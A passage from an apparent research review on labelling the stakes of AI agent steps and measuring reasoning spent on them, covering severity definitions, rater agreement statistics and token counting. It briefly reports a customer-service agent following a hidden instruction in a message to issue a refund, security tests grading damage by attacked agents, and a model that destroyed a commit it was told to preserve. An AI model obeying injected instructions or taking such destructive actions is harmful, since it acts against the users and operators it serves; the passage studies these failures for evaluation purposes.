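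A severity label therefore needs a stated setting. Deleting old backups may lose the company in the invented run 100 hours, but the same deletion on a student's hobby server might take up only an evening. The weakness of this definition is that someone has to estimate a loss that may never happen. He and colleagues acknowledge that they estimated consequences rather than observing harm in deployment.

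### The difference a step makes to the outcome

Replaying the run replaces some of this judgement with an experiment. The researcher returns the agent to its state just before step *i* and lets it finish the run after a good action, then does the same after a bad one. The stakes are the difference in expected loss:

$$D_i = E[L \mid s_i, a^-] - E[L \mid s_i, a^+]$$

Here *L* is the total loss at the end of the run, *sᵢ* is the state before the step, *a⁻* is the bad action and *a⁺* the good one. The average covers many replays, because the agent may continue differently each time.

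The idea resembles state importance in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

*Q(s, a)* is the total reward the program can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then carries on as usual. The importance of a state is the difference between the *Q* values of its best and worst actions. *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes importance advising, in which a teacher program has a limited number of hints to give a student and saves them for states whose importance exceeds a threshold. Reasoning tokens could be rationed the same way.

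*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that guidance is not always useful in important states. In a small version of Pac-Man, the states next to the food scored as important because eating it or moving away makes a large difference, but nobody would expect the player to need guidance there. This is evidence against using importance to decide where help is needed, but not against using it to measure stakes. The choice next to the food is easy but has large consequences, like a deletion that a person has already confirmed.

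Using the worst possible action is a bigger problem for agents. An agent with a command line could delete the production database at any step, including step 2, where it only needs to read a folder. The gap between the best and worst actions would then be about the same throughout the run, so every step would count as high-stakes. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) calls the worst-action baseline pessimistic and gives an alternative that compares the best action with the one the student has just taken. For an agent's run, *a⁻* should be a mistake the agent might plausibly make at the step being measured, such as a wrong path in the deletion command.

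*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) trains software agents with a version of this comparison. It restores the state at a chosen step, draws an action other than the one the agent took, lets the agent finish, and subtracts the new run's reward from the original run's. With only one replay per step, the estimate can be very inaccurate.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) has an agent choose again at the same step, with the same model, and compares the outcomes over many replays. In one example, a customer-service agent reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. It looks up the order, decides to refund, makes the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The refund call does the harm, but the agent decided to make it one step earlier.

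This method needs an extra rule to find the decisive step. Choosing again at an early step also reruns every later step, so an irrelevant first step can seem to change the outcome. Shah's rule picks the latest step at which a new choice still changes the outcome by a statistically clear amount, after which the result is settled.

If an agent is usually right, redrawing its action from the same model will usually give the right action again. If it gets the backup deletion wrong 5% of the time, redrawing a correct deletion gives an average loss of 5 hours, even though the mistake loses 100. Shah's method works well for finding the cause of a failure that has already happened, but to label stakes, the researcher has to force the mistake.

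Replay also requires a copy of everything the agent can affect. Shah used simulated tools and left real side effects out of scope, since actions such as sending an email can't be undone before running the step again.

In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared failed and successful runs of the same task. They called a deviation decisive if it was the earliest point where the failed run departed from the successful one. They then tested whether failures in τ-Bench, a set of simulated airline and retail customer-service tasks, come mainly from state-changing steps, such as cancelling a booking. These steps made up only 14–18% of the total. For each run, they measured how much the number of state-changing actions differed from that in a successful run, and did the same for all other actions.

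Each extra mismatch in state-changing actions cut the odds of success by 55% to 96%, depending on the model and the kind of task, while each extra mismatch in other actions cut them by 1% to 19%. The gap is partly due to scoring, because τ-Bench judges a run largely by the final contents of a database, which only state-changing actions can alter. The counts also don't capture whether an agent understood what it read, so if it opens the policy once but misses the exception, only the later deletion counts as a mismatch. Every failed task counts the same, so the results show where runs fail but not how serious each failure is.

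### The harm that occurred

The remaining option is to record the loss that each step actually caused. In the run with the missed exception, the loss is 100 hours for step 8 and zero for every other step. If the agent had read the whole policy and deleted the right files, the loss would be zero for every step.

A separate benchmark, also called *SABER* (2026), comes close to this definition. It gives coding agents a working project and judges each completed run by what the agent did and the state the project was left in. Its sandboxes lack features of real production systems, such as cloud permissions, long-running services and many simultaneous users, so some kinds of damage cannot occur in them.

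Actual harm is the most direct evidence of a step's stakes, but it is a poor label for individual steps. Losses are rare, so most dangerous steps would get a zero. The label also depends on the agent's reasoning, which can prevent the harm. Suppose an agent reasons for a long time before every dangerous deletion and so never makes a mistake. No harm is recorded at those steps, so the agent appears to have reasoned most where nothing was at stake. If a second agent rushes the same deletions and sometimes gets them wrong, harm is recorded at steps where it reasoned little. A correlation between reasoning and recorded harm would penalise both agents, although only the second deserves it.

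### Hard cases

The table applies all five definitions to the run with the missed exception. The L0–L6 column leaves out the attacker condition and treats every deletion as irreversible, as Owiredu-Ashley's list of tools does. The outcome differences are invented and rounded, assuming that mistakes at steps 1, 3 and 4 lead to the wrong deletion in 20%, 90% and 10% of replays respectively.

| Step | Reversibility class | L0–L6 | Loss if wrong (class 0–2) | Outcome difference (hours) | Harm in this run (hours) |
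|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan the work | R0 | L0 | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| 2. Read the log folder | R0 | L0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3. Read the backup policy | R0 | L0 | 2 | 90 | 0 |
| 4. List old backups | R0 | L0 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 5. Compress logs | R1 | L2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6. Write a clean-up script | R1 | L2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7. Force-delete the build cache | R2 | L3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 8. Delete old backups | R4 | L4 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
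| 9. Change the retention setting | R1 | L4 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 10. Email the team | R4 | L4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Force-deleting the cache counts as high-stakes only if the definition considers just the command and ignores the files. R2 is correct, but to assign it, a rule must account for the fact that the folder holds a cache the system can rebuild. A cruder rule would put every forced deletion in R4. An agent that reasons at length whenever it sees the word "delete" would then appear to be responding to the stakes.

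Reading the policy gets the lowest label under both reversibility and the L0–L6 scale, although 90 hours depend on it. Those definitions would give an agent no credit for reading the policy carefully. Replay captures this dependence but counts the loss twice, because the outcome differences for steps 3 and 8 add up to 190 hours, while deleting the backups can lose only 100. Each figure is correct on its own, since catching the mistake at either step would prevent the loss.

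Shah addresses this by dividing the blame using Shapley values, which average each step's effect over every combination of the other steps. In an artificial run that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong, those steps received 0.44 and 0.45 of a total effect of 0.91, and a third, irrelevant step received almost nothing. Dividing the blame is necessary when adding up losses across steps. For comparing stakes with reasoning, the full loss is better, because careful reasoning at step 3 could save all 90 hours by itself.

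Steps that each look minor can add up to a large loss. Suppose the agent deletes 100 daily backup files with 100 separate commands, and each file takes an hour to recreate. Each command counts as a one-hour loss, and the L0–L6 chain rule does not apply because the level never rises. Kang and colleagues' score for a sequence has the same gap, since a hundred steps with small losses score the same as one. The best approach is to assign the total loss to the step where the agent commits to the whole series. The order of steps can also matter. If every backup has two copies, data is lost only when the agent deletes the second, so the label has to reflect what the agent has already deleted.

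Reversibility and the L0–L6 scale can't be used to grade a harmful failure to act, because there is no action to classify. Suppose the list at step 4 shows that no backup has succeeded for three weeks, but the agent, whose task is to free disk space, never mentions it, and a disk fails a week later. A label based on the loss if the step goes wrong can cover this case if raters are told to count omissions as errors. Replay can cover it too, if one of the alternative actions is to alert someone.

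The agent could have given a warning at any point from step 5 onwards, so the omission doesn't belong to any one step. A rule like Shah's would assign it to the last step where a warning would still have prevented the loss, which here is step 10, the email to the team. The stakes of the email then depend on what it leaves out as well as what it contains, and could be far above one hour.

Kang and colleagues' experiments also show that stopping an agent has a downside. They ran six models on customer-service tasks and blocked every state-changing call with a recovery score below 0.8. On the retail tasks, average reward fell for five of the six models, and gpt-oss-120B's dropped from 0.455 to 0.213. Kang and colleagues point out that reward measures completed tasks, not harm, but a customer who is owed a refund and doesn't get one is still worse off.

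### Keeping likelihood out of the label

The expected loss at a step depends partly on the chance that the agent makes a mistake and the chance that a mistake, once made, leads to a loss. The label should include the second probability. Deleting the wrong backups does no damage unless someone later needs them, so the 100 hours should be an average over cases where the backups are needed and cases where they aren't.

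The stakes label *w* should measure the loss a mistake would cause, without including the chance of the mistake. The formula for the ideal amount of reasoning already multiplies *w* by that chance, so using expected loss as *w* would count it twice. For example, an explicitly confirmed deletion with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a 100-hour loss has an expected loss of 0.1 hours, but the formula would treat it as 0.0001 hours. A script with a 40% chance of a one-hour bug has an expected loss of 0.4 hours and may well deserve more reasoning than the deletion, but the formula already accounts for this when *w* is the loss alone.

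A combined label would also partly measure difficulty. Models often reason longer on harder problems, so an agent that ignored consequences could still reason more at steps with higher labels.

The chance of a mistake also varies between agents and changes with reasoning. If it counted toward the stakes, the same deletion would be high-stakes for a weak model and low-stakes for a strong one, so researchers couldn't use one set of labels to compare them. Labeling steps by recorded harm has the same problem to a greater degree, because a step that needs careful reasoning gets a lower label when the agent reasons carefully and avoids harm.

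Rating how high-stakes a step is requires some judgement of likelihood. A rater who imagines the worst conceivable mistake will call every step dangerous, so the label has to cover only plausible mistakes. Deciding what is plausible means judging which mistakes are more likely than others if the agent makes one, which doesn't require estimating how often the agent makes mistakes.

### Choosing a definition for each use

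The best label for measuring whether an agent reasons more at high-stakes steps is the loss that would result if the step went wrong in its stated setting. This label exists for every step, doesn't depend on how the agent behaved, and can cover omissions and mistakes that cause harm later. The rater needs to see the steps that rely on the one being labeled, and should record the loss a mistake would cause even if the agent made none.

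Classifying steps by the kind of action is more practical for a live system that must decide before each call whether to require extra reasoning or a person's approval. A rule can often identify the kind of action from the call and its arguments, without judging severity each time. Fewer than one in five steps in Cuadron and colleagues' tests changed state, so checking all of those steps would leave most of a run unaffected. Such a rule still needs a separate trigger for reading steps like step 3.

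The L0–L6 scale suits security tests, which measure how much damage an attack did and can use the attacker's goal to tell harmful actions from ordinary work. Replaying every step to label it is impractical, but researchers can replay a sample in a copied environment as a check, particularly early steps whose effects a rater may miss.

Researchers can test the labels against records of real harm. If the labels are predictive, mistakes at steps with high labels should have caused more harm than mistakes at steps with low ones. The comparison should include only steps that went wrong, because the many dangerous steps that went right would otherwise make the high labels look exaggerated.

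## Who rates severity and how far raters agree

A person, a rule or a model has to estimate how much would be lost if a step went wrong. The estimate is useful for this measurement only if the agent's reasoning did not influence it and another rater would give roughly the same one.

### What an independent rating requires

Suppose a rater reads the disk-space run with the agent's reasoning included. She sees 1,400 tokens about the clean-up script at step 6, but only 300 about the production backups at step 8. The longer passage may lead her to rate the script as more severe than she would have from the command alone. Severity ratings would then correlate with reasoning length because the length had influenced the ratings. Raters, including model raters, should therefore not see the reasoning or its length.

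Raters should not see the outcome either. A rater who knows that step 8 destroyed files the company needed will be more likely to call the deletion severe than one who knows only that the agent deleted old backups. Her label would then partly reflect whether the agent made a mistake, which depends on how well it reasoned.

Hiding the outcome from raters is difficult because they also need to see the later steps that rely on the step they are rating. A reasonable compromise is to show the task, the setting and the list of actions, but remove the reasoning, the error messages and the final state. Comments the agent wrote inside scripts should go too, since they can contain reasoning. Raters may still spot a mistake in the list of actions, so the instructions should tell them not to let it change their ratings.

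Researchers also need to finalize the labels before comparing them with reasoning lengths. Otherwise, they could move the line between level 1 and level 2 after seeing the data to make the agent look better or worse. The model under test should not rate its own steps, because it may miss the same dangers when rating that it missed when acting.

Published studies often meet only some of these conditions, because they had other purposes. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents complete permitted work and refuse forbidden work, and its raters read the agent's scratchpad from each run. In *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), experts marked each step of a task as harmful or harmless after seeing a model's proposed answer. The severity labels from He and colleagues come closer to independence. They describe the task, and the people and models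 that assigned them did not work from an agent's reasoning.

### A protocol for rating steps

In He and colleagues' study, three people rated the severity of 150 software tasks: a co-author, a computer scientist with a PhD from outside the project, and a graduate student. A model had already sorted the tasks into severity classes, and the researchers sampled from each class separately. Each person practised on nine tasks with reference labels, then rated 165 items in random order. Fifteen of these were hidden duplicates, included to test whether a rater gives the same item the same label twice. The raters did not see the correct fix or one another's answers.

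To rate an agent's steps, researchers first need a rubric that defines each severity level by the loss a mistake would cause in a stated setting. For the disk-space run, level 0 could mean less than 20 minutes of repair work, level 1 up to three hours, level 2 up to 30 hours, and level 3 anything more. The rubric should also include an example of each level, a rule for treating omissions, and a definition of a plausible mistake.

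The choice of steps to rate matters as much as the rubric. Only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's data appeared irreversible, so a random sample of 500 steps would contain about four. A better sample combines many steps that a simple rule marks as possibly dangerous with a random sample of the rest, so that steps like reading the policy can also appear. Researchers then need to weight the two groups by how common they are when calculating any figure meant to describe whole runs.

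During the warm-up, raters discuss their disagreements and the researchers revise unclear parts of the rubric. Ma and colleagues used about 10% of their tasks for this, and only experts who reached a set level of agreement with the lead raters went on to the main work. After the warm-up, the rubric should stay fixed, and at least three raters should score each step independently.

Researchers should calculate agreement before anyone resolves the raters' differences, because afterwards it reflects their negotiation rather than their independent judgments. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, two experts labelled 198 outputs without knowing which model had produced them, what score an automatic judge had given, or what the other expert had answered. A third expert resolved the differences only after the researchers had calculated agreement.

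He and colleagues gave each task the label that most of its three raters chose. They put the eight tasks on which all three raters chose different classes into the middle class. This method is simple, but ratings of low, medium and high don't show that a task is medium. If researchers keep the individual labels, they can check whether a result holds without the disputed tasks.

### Cohen's kappa

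The share of items two raters agree on can be misleading when most items belong to one class. Suppose two raters each review the same 100 steps and mark 10 as high-stakes. Even if they have no high-stakes steps in common, they still agree on 80 of the 100 steps, because neither rater marked those 80 as high-stakes.

| | B: high-stakes | B: not high-stakes |
|---|---|---|
| **A: high-stakes** | 5 | 5 |
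| **A: not high-stakes** | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 steps, but they share only half of their high-stakes steps. Two raters who each picked 10 steps at random would agree on 82 on average: 0.1 × 0.1 of the steps as high-stakes and 0.9 × 0.9 as not. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *pₒ* is the observed share of agreement and *pₑ* is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For A and B, it is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A third rater who marked no steps as high-stakes would also agree with A on 90% of steps, but their kappa with A would be zero.

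Kappa in this form treats all disagreements equally. A weighted kappa penalizes disagreements more when the labels are further apart. With quadratic weights, a gap of two levels counts four times as much as a gap of one. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are related statistics that handle more than two raters, and both equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

### Agreement on the severity of software tasks

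He and colleagues compared ratings from people, two versions of a model judge, and a keyword rule. Their main judge, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, was shown the correct fix when rating each task. They also had it rate the tasks from the problem report alone, as a deployed system would have to. Later they replaced Qwen with a DeepSeek model, using the same instructions and information.

| Comparison | Items | Kappa |
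|---|---|---|
| Each person with their own earlier label | 15 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.79 |
| Qwen with the fix, and the human majority | 75 | 0.50 |
| Qwen without the fix, and the human majority | 75 | 0.52 |
| Word rule, and the human majority | 75 | 0.22 |
| Qwen without the fix, and Qwen with it | 300 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the fix, and Qwen with it | 300 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek with the fix, and Qwen with it | 300 | 0.18 |
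| The same two judges on database tasks | 140 | 0.14 |

The people were consistent with themselves, but there were only 15 duplicates, and the 0.79 reflects just two changed answers. Self-consistency is also a weaker test than agreement, since a rater can consistently apply a strange standard. The study does not report how far the three people agreed with one another, which makes it hard to judge how good a kappa of 0.50 is. If the people reach only 0.55, the model is nearly as good as another person, but if they reach 0.85, it is far behind.

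The 0.50 and 0.52 both come from Qwen, so they are not independent confirmations. Changing the model affected agreement more than hiding the fix did. Qwen's ratings without seeing the fix agreed fairly well with its ratings after seeing it, but Qwen and DeepSeek agreed poorly when both had the same information.

Much of the disagreement between Qwen and DeepSeek comes from their different thresholds for the most severe class. Qwen put 14.7% of the 300 tasks in that class and DeepSeek put 54.7% there. Their ratings therefore had to differ on at least 120 tasks, even if both ranked every task in the same order, and they actually differed on 156. Agreement could not have exceeded 60%, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.37 given the chance agreement that the published figures imply.

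He and colleagues conclude that the two judges have different thresholds but a common idea of severity, and the gap in the most severe class is consistent with that. But the totals alone don't show how similarly the judges ordered the tasks, because the judges may also have drawn the line between the lowest and middle classes in different places. He and colleagues did not compare DeepSeek's labels with the human majority, so it is unclear which judge's threshold is closer to people's.

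### Agreement on tools and actions

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*, labelled 6,108 tools on a five-level risk scale, from read-only tools to those that could cause large-scale harm. Three AI systems rated each tool from its name and description. The researchers kept identical labels, took the median when labels spanned two neighbouring levels, and reviewed wider disagreements themselves. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.86 on a collection with standardised descriptions but 0.52 on a more varied one, where descriptions were often vague. Some disagreement between raters therefore comes from a lack of information, and a fuller description of the step can reduce it.

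A person who could not see the released labels then rated 150 randomly chosen tools. These ratings matched the labels exactly for 60.0% of the tools, with a weighted kappa of 0.36. Since about 62% of the released labels are at the lowest level, someone who called every tool safe would have matched them about as often. At the released rates, a random sample of 150 would contain only about eight or nine tools at level 3 or above, so this check provides little evidence about the labels that matter most here. Each label also covers a tool in general rather than a particular call, so deleting the build cache and deleting the production backups with the same tool would get the same label.

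In *AgentBoundary*, trained raters scored the risk of an agent's executed tool calls from 0 to 3. Raters who scored the same runs gave the same risk score 91.5% of the time, compared with 49.6% for the agent's helpfulness. These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement, and raters could agree often just by calling most runs harmless, since the automatic judge rated more than 90% of runs safe for 14 of the 17 systems in the main test. Counting scores one level apart as agreement raised the risk figure only to 91.7%, so raters who disagreed on risk were almost always at least two levels apart.

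High agreement also doesn't show that the raters are right. When Owiredu-Ashley asked three models to grade 188 records of attacked agents on the L0–L6 scale, alpha was 0.91. The models did not see one another's grades or the rule-based program's, but all three gave L4 to every run that the program had graded L6, the level for escalating chains. Owiredu-Ashley treats this as a shared blind spot, but the models may have applied the written definition more faithfully than the program, because an email to the attacker followed by a deletion does not rise in severity on this scale. A person has to read the runs to find out.

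High agreement can be even less informative when raters start from a model's draft. Ma and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.82 for their step-by-step harm labels, but their experts were confirming or correcting such a draft, and any tendency to accept it would raise the figure. Waghmare and Sufi's reversibility classes have the same problem, because the reviewer approved 139 of his 148 ratings in batches that an AI had proposed. They report no kappa because they had no second, independent set of ratings.

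### Order and thresholds

A rater ranking two steps only has to decide which mistake would be worse. Rating them on a scale also requires a standard for how bad a mistake must be to count as "severe", an assumption about the setting, and a limit on which mistakes are plausible. A rater who imagines worse mistakes than her colleagues do will rate every step higher but rank the steps in much the same order.

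Disagreements that mostly go in one direction suggest that one rater is stricter than another. Waghmare and Sufi's reviewer disagreed with the draft labels on 73 tools and gave a higher rating on 67 of them. Owiredu-Ashley's three models rated severity an average of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.01 levels higher than the program did. Alpha can be high despite such differences in strictness.

Kappa does not distinguish disagreement about the order of steps from disagreement about the threshold. Raters A and B in the earlier example used the same threshold but differed on half of their choices, and kappa was 0.44. If B instead marked 30 steps as high-stakes, including all 10 of A's, the two might agree perfectly on the order, but kappa would be 0.41. Reporting a rank correlation and the share of items each rater puts in the top class, along with kappa, shows the difference.

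In *CAPSafe*, Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) found that raters largely agreed on how to order hazards by severity. They had two models score 41 household hazards, such as wiping a hot stove burner, from 1 to 10, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.94. They then averaged the scores and divided the hazards into four levels, with cutoffs at 4, 7 and 8.5. Three people compared 30 pairs of hazards from different levels, and their majority vote matched the order of the levels in 28 pairs. A third model's judgments matched that order in 84% of all pairs from different levels.

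These comparisons do not test the cut-offs. If both models had scored every hazard one point higher, the correlation and the human comparisons would be unchanged, but a hazard with a score of 6.5 would have moved from moderate to high. Agreement on order also depends on the items being ranked. When DeepSeek and GPT-4o scored software tasks from He and colleagues on a scale of 0 to 100, the rank correlation between the two models was only 0.50 on one set and 0.40 on another. Household hazards may be easier to rank than software faults.

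The threshold a rater uses for "high-stakes" affects the recall and precision that researchers calculate afterwards. Suppose an agent reasons at length at 20 of 100 steps. A strict rater marks 10 steps as high-stakes, and eight of them are among those 20, so recall is 80% (8 of 10) and precision is 40% (8 of 20). A lenient rater marks 40 steps, including the strict rater's 10, and 16 of them are among the 20. Recall is now 40% (16 of 40) and precision is 80% (16 of 20), although the agent's behavior is the same. The agent would seem to reason at length too often under the strict ratings, and to miss most of the high-stakes steps under the lenient ones.

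A rank correlation is less sensitive to the exact severity ratings because it uses only their order. But if a rater puts half the steps in the top level, those steps are tied, and the correlation can't show whether the agent reasoned most at the worst of them. A cost-weighted loss takes its weights from the severity labels, so it changes whenever they do. For example, the advantage of favouring severe tasks shrinks when a judge calls most tasks severe.

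The best way to handle disagreement between raters is to report results separately for each rater's labels and at more than one severity cut-off. If a conclusion reverses depending on whose labels are used, it reflects differences between the raters. Researchers can also ask people to compare pairs of steps, then set one cut-off in concrete terms, such as 10 hours of repair work.

### Checking labels against what maintainers did

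Raters can agree on labels that don't reflect real consequences, so He and colleagues looked for decisions that other people had already made. Software maintainers sometimes backport a repair, which means copying it from the current version into older versions that people still use. This takes extra work, so maintainers presumably do it more often for serious faults.

They found backporting records for 297 of the 300 tasks. Maintainers had backported 8.3% of the fixes in Qwen's lowest severity class (5 of 60), 20.6% in the middle class (40 of 194) and 41.9% in the highest (18 of 43). The odds of backporting were 3.3 times as high in the highest class as in the other two combined.

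Part of that gap comes from differences between projects. Some projects never backport anything, and if they also have fewer severe faults, the rates will rise with severity even if no maintainer considered it. When He and colleagues compared tasks only within the same project, the odds ratio fell to 1.76 (p = 0.14). A difference that large could easily arise by chance, although 43 severe tasks spread over several projects are too few to rule out a real effect. Among projects that backport at all, the rates rose with severity from 19.2% to 36.3% to 47.4%, a statistically significant trend (p = 0.024). That comparison still mixes projects that backport often with projects that seldom do.

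Other records gave less support. Neither the time maintainers took to accept a fix nor the number of comments on it differed between the severity classes. In the Django project, maintainers had classified 26.7% of the tasks in the lowest class as bugs, compared with 69.7% and 78.8% of those in the other two classes, but this may show only that the maintainers and Qwen can both tell a defect from a cosmetic change.

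The backport check is modest evidence that Qwen ranks tasks in roughly the right order, but it doesn't show where the line between the classes should be. Repeating the check with DeepSeek's labels would help, because DeepSeek might rank tasks better than Qwen even though it put over half of them in the top class. For an operations agent, the equivalent records are incident reports, staff hours spent restoring data, and company rules about which commands need a second person's approval.

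### What an ordered scale leaves out

Severity labels give an order but don't show how much more serious one level is than another. In the disk-space run, the email to the team is level 1 and the backup deletion is level 3. Using the labels as weights makes the deletion three times as serious as the email, but measured by repair time it is 100 times as serious. He et al. used weights of 0, 1 and 2 in their main analysis and reran it with four other sets, including 1, 3 and 10. The ranking of their methods stayed the same, but the advantage over difficulty-based allocation ranged from 17.7% to 29.9%.

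A scale also hides differences within a level. Under the rubric above, losses of 40 hours and 4,000 hours are both level 3, while losses of 2.9 and 3.1 hours fall on different levels. Louis Anthony Cox calls the grouping of very different losses "range compression" in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), a critique of the grids that many organisations use to combine likelihood and severity categories.

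Cox also shows that such a grid can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose a grid divides severity at a 10-hour loss and likelihood at 10%. A step with a 90% chance of a nine-hour loss falls in the lower severity band and the upper likelihood band. A step with an 11% chance of an 11-hour loss falls in the upper band for both, so it gets the higher rating even though its expected loss is 1.2 hours and the other step's is 8.1. A company's existing risk ratings are therefore a poor source of severity labels if they include likelihood.

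Asking raters for a rough number of hours, to the nearest factor of ten, avoids some of this. It preserves how much steps differ in severity and has no top level that would group the largest losses together. The estimates will still be crude, and under the exponential error curve, an error of a factor of ten shifts the ideal length by more tokens than the agent used at any step except the clean-up script.

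## Measuring the reasoning spent on a step

In the disk-space run, the agent used 300 reasoning tokens before deleting the production backups. Counting tokens takes no judgment, unlike assigning a severity label, but the count covers only what the model wrote just before the command. The agent may have decided which backups to delete several steps earlier, or checked the files with a tool and had little left to reason about.

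### What the count includes

He and colleagues used OpenAI's reported token counts for o4-mini, but they could measure DeepSeek-R1's reasoning directly because the model returned it as readable text. Other interfaces return a summary, whose length is a poor guide to the length of the original reasoning. If a provider reports a count, researchers should use it, even when some text is also available. Outsiders currently have to trust that the reported count is accurate. Sun and colleagues object that customers pay for hidden reasoning they cannot inspect, and they want providers to make the charges verifiable.

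If the interface reports only total output tokens, a step that writes a long script will seem to involve a lot of reasoning. Researchers can subtract the tokens in the visible text and the command from the total. Models also split text into tokens differently, so it is safer to compare steps within one model than across models.

A count of reasoning tokens misses deliberation outside the reasoning block, such as a message in which the agent explains why it will read the retention policy before deleting anything. Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, ran two open models, Gemma and Qwen, inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. With reasoning switched on, reasoning tokens made up 46–68% of Gemma's output and 29–41% of Qwen's. The rest was tool calls and messages.

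One response from a model can also contain several tool calls. It is better to treat such a response as one step, with the severity label of its worst action, than to divide its reasoning tokens among the calls. If an agent reasons for 1,000 tokens and then deletes the build cache and the production backups in the same response, assigning 500 tokens to each deletion would be arbitrary. If a tool call starts a second agent, that agent's steps need their own labels and token counts, because a dangerous command may be among them.

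### Reasoning that serves later steps

Agents generally keep their earlier reasoning in context until they finish the request, so the plan at step 1 can still guide the deletion at step 8. In *When Should Agents Think?*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how many later actions a piece of reasoning supports. They took successful runs by the open model Qwen3.5-9B on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. In each run they picked a step, kept the reasoning up to that point, and deleted all later reasoning, leaving the actions and results in place. They then had the model choose each later action again four times and recorded how often it matched the original. Some reasoning supported only the next action, and some supported several.

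Generating four new actions at every step is expensive, so they looked for a cheaper signal. They used the probability that the model assigns to the reference action, averaged over its tokens on a logarithmic scale:

$$\ell(a_j \mid h) = \frac{1}{M_j}\sum_{m=1}^{M_j} \log P(a_{j,m} \mid h, a_{j,<m}), \qquad d_j = \ell(a_j \mid h_{\text{full}}) - \ell(a_j \mid h_{\text{cut}})$$

Here *a_j* is the reference action at step *j*, *M_j* is its length in tokens, and *h* is the history the model sees, with the reasoning either complete or cut. The drop *d_j* measures how much less likely the action becomes without the reasoning. The model generally still chose the action when the drop was small, but often missed it when the drop was large.

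Their training method, RACE, applies this test to a whole run. It starts at the second step, deletes that step's reasoning, and recomputes the likelihood of the step's action and every later action. RACE keeps the deletion only if no likelihood falls by more than 0.001, and the next test starts from the shortened history. The remaining reasoning is what the run needed, and the researchers trained the model to leave out the rest.

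The model trained with RACE used fewer reasoning tokens than the same model trained without it: 32% fewer on ScienceWorld, 80% on WebShop, 46% on a set of tasks in simulated phone and email apps, and 62% on questions that require searching. The two models' success rates were within 1.4 percentage points of each other on all four. On ScienceWorld, the model trained with RACE took 70% of its steps without any new reasoning.

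Two of their example runs show why this matters for high-stakes steps. In one, the trained model had to buy a specific tray of chocolates. It reasoned about the search terms, and again when the product description did not mention individual wrapping. After finding that detail on another page, it clicked "Buy Now" without reasoning. In the other, it had to email a birth certificate to the user's husband. It reasoned about the address and the attachment while preparing the email, then sent it without further reasoning. Buying and sending are the hardest steps to undo, and a step-by-step count gives zero for both, although the model had already decided what to buy and where to send the file.

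Researchers can correct for this by also crediting a step with the earlier reasoning that its action depends on. For step 8, they would delete the reasoning at each earlier step in turn and see whether the deletion command becomes less likely. If the command depends on the plan (900 tokens), the reading of the policy (80) and the listing of old backups (120), adding these to step 8's own 300 tokens gives a credited total of 1,400. The plan is also credited to the other steps it supports, so its tokens are counted more than once. The credited totals, like the outcome differences from replay, can therefore be used to compare steps but not to divide a budget among them.

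RACE uses the same threshold however serious an error would be. Suppose an agent writes the correct deletion command 99.5% of the time with reasoning and 95% without, and that the correct command can be written only one way. Removing the reasoning then lowers the command's log-probability by 0.046. Over a 50-token command, that is 0.0009 per token, just under the threshold, so RACE could delete the reasoning. But if each mistake loses 100 hours, the reasoning saves an average of 4.5 hours. To study stakes, researchers should measure the drop in log-probability over the whole action and set a stricter threshold where an error would do more harm.

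### Checks made through tools

An agent that reasons less may take more steps. Sun and colleagues looked at tasks that GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, solved at every effort setting. It averaged 21.5 model calls per task with reasoning off, compared with 5.4 at low effort. The runs without reasoning cost 4.58 times as much, because each call processed the growing history again. Some of the extra steps may replace reasoning. For example, an agent that lists the files a command would delete before deleting them has been careful without using many reasoning tokens.

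Extra steps can also be wasteful. On a set of data analysis tasks, Yuan and colleagues' Gemma agent averaged 18.0 turns with reasoning and 108.8 without, and one run reached 786. Without reasoning, the agent tried to edit files 2,757 times, and 95.4% of those attempts failed, often because it repeated an edit that had just failed. Researchers therefore have to count checks separately from retries.

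Sun and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to label what agents were doing at each point, including planning a check, running one, and comparing the result with what the agent expected. Agents did more checking as well as more reasoning with more effort. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest effort levels, checking labels rose from 6.6 to 12.3 per run. On tasks it failed at both levels, they rose from 4.3 to 5.5. These comparisons can't be used to tell whether checking helps, because they include only tasks whose result was the same at both levels.

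More checks don't guarantee a safer run. On a task named sanitize-git-repo, the open model GLM-5.2 checked its work more at maximum effort, but it also rewrote the repository's history and removed a commit it was supposed to preserve. Its lower-effort run passed. With only one run at each level, this shows only that heavy checking and a damaging action can occur together.

Some agents also have a "think" tool, which only gives the model a place to write down its thoughts. Cheng and colleagues include one among the methods they compare. Researchers should count the text written in this tool as reasoning, even though it is recorded as a tool call. They should report real checks, such as reading a file, separately, because nobody knows how many reasoning tokens a check is equivalent to.

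### Longer inputs, shorter reasoning

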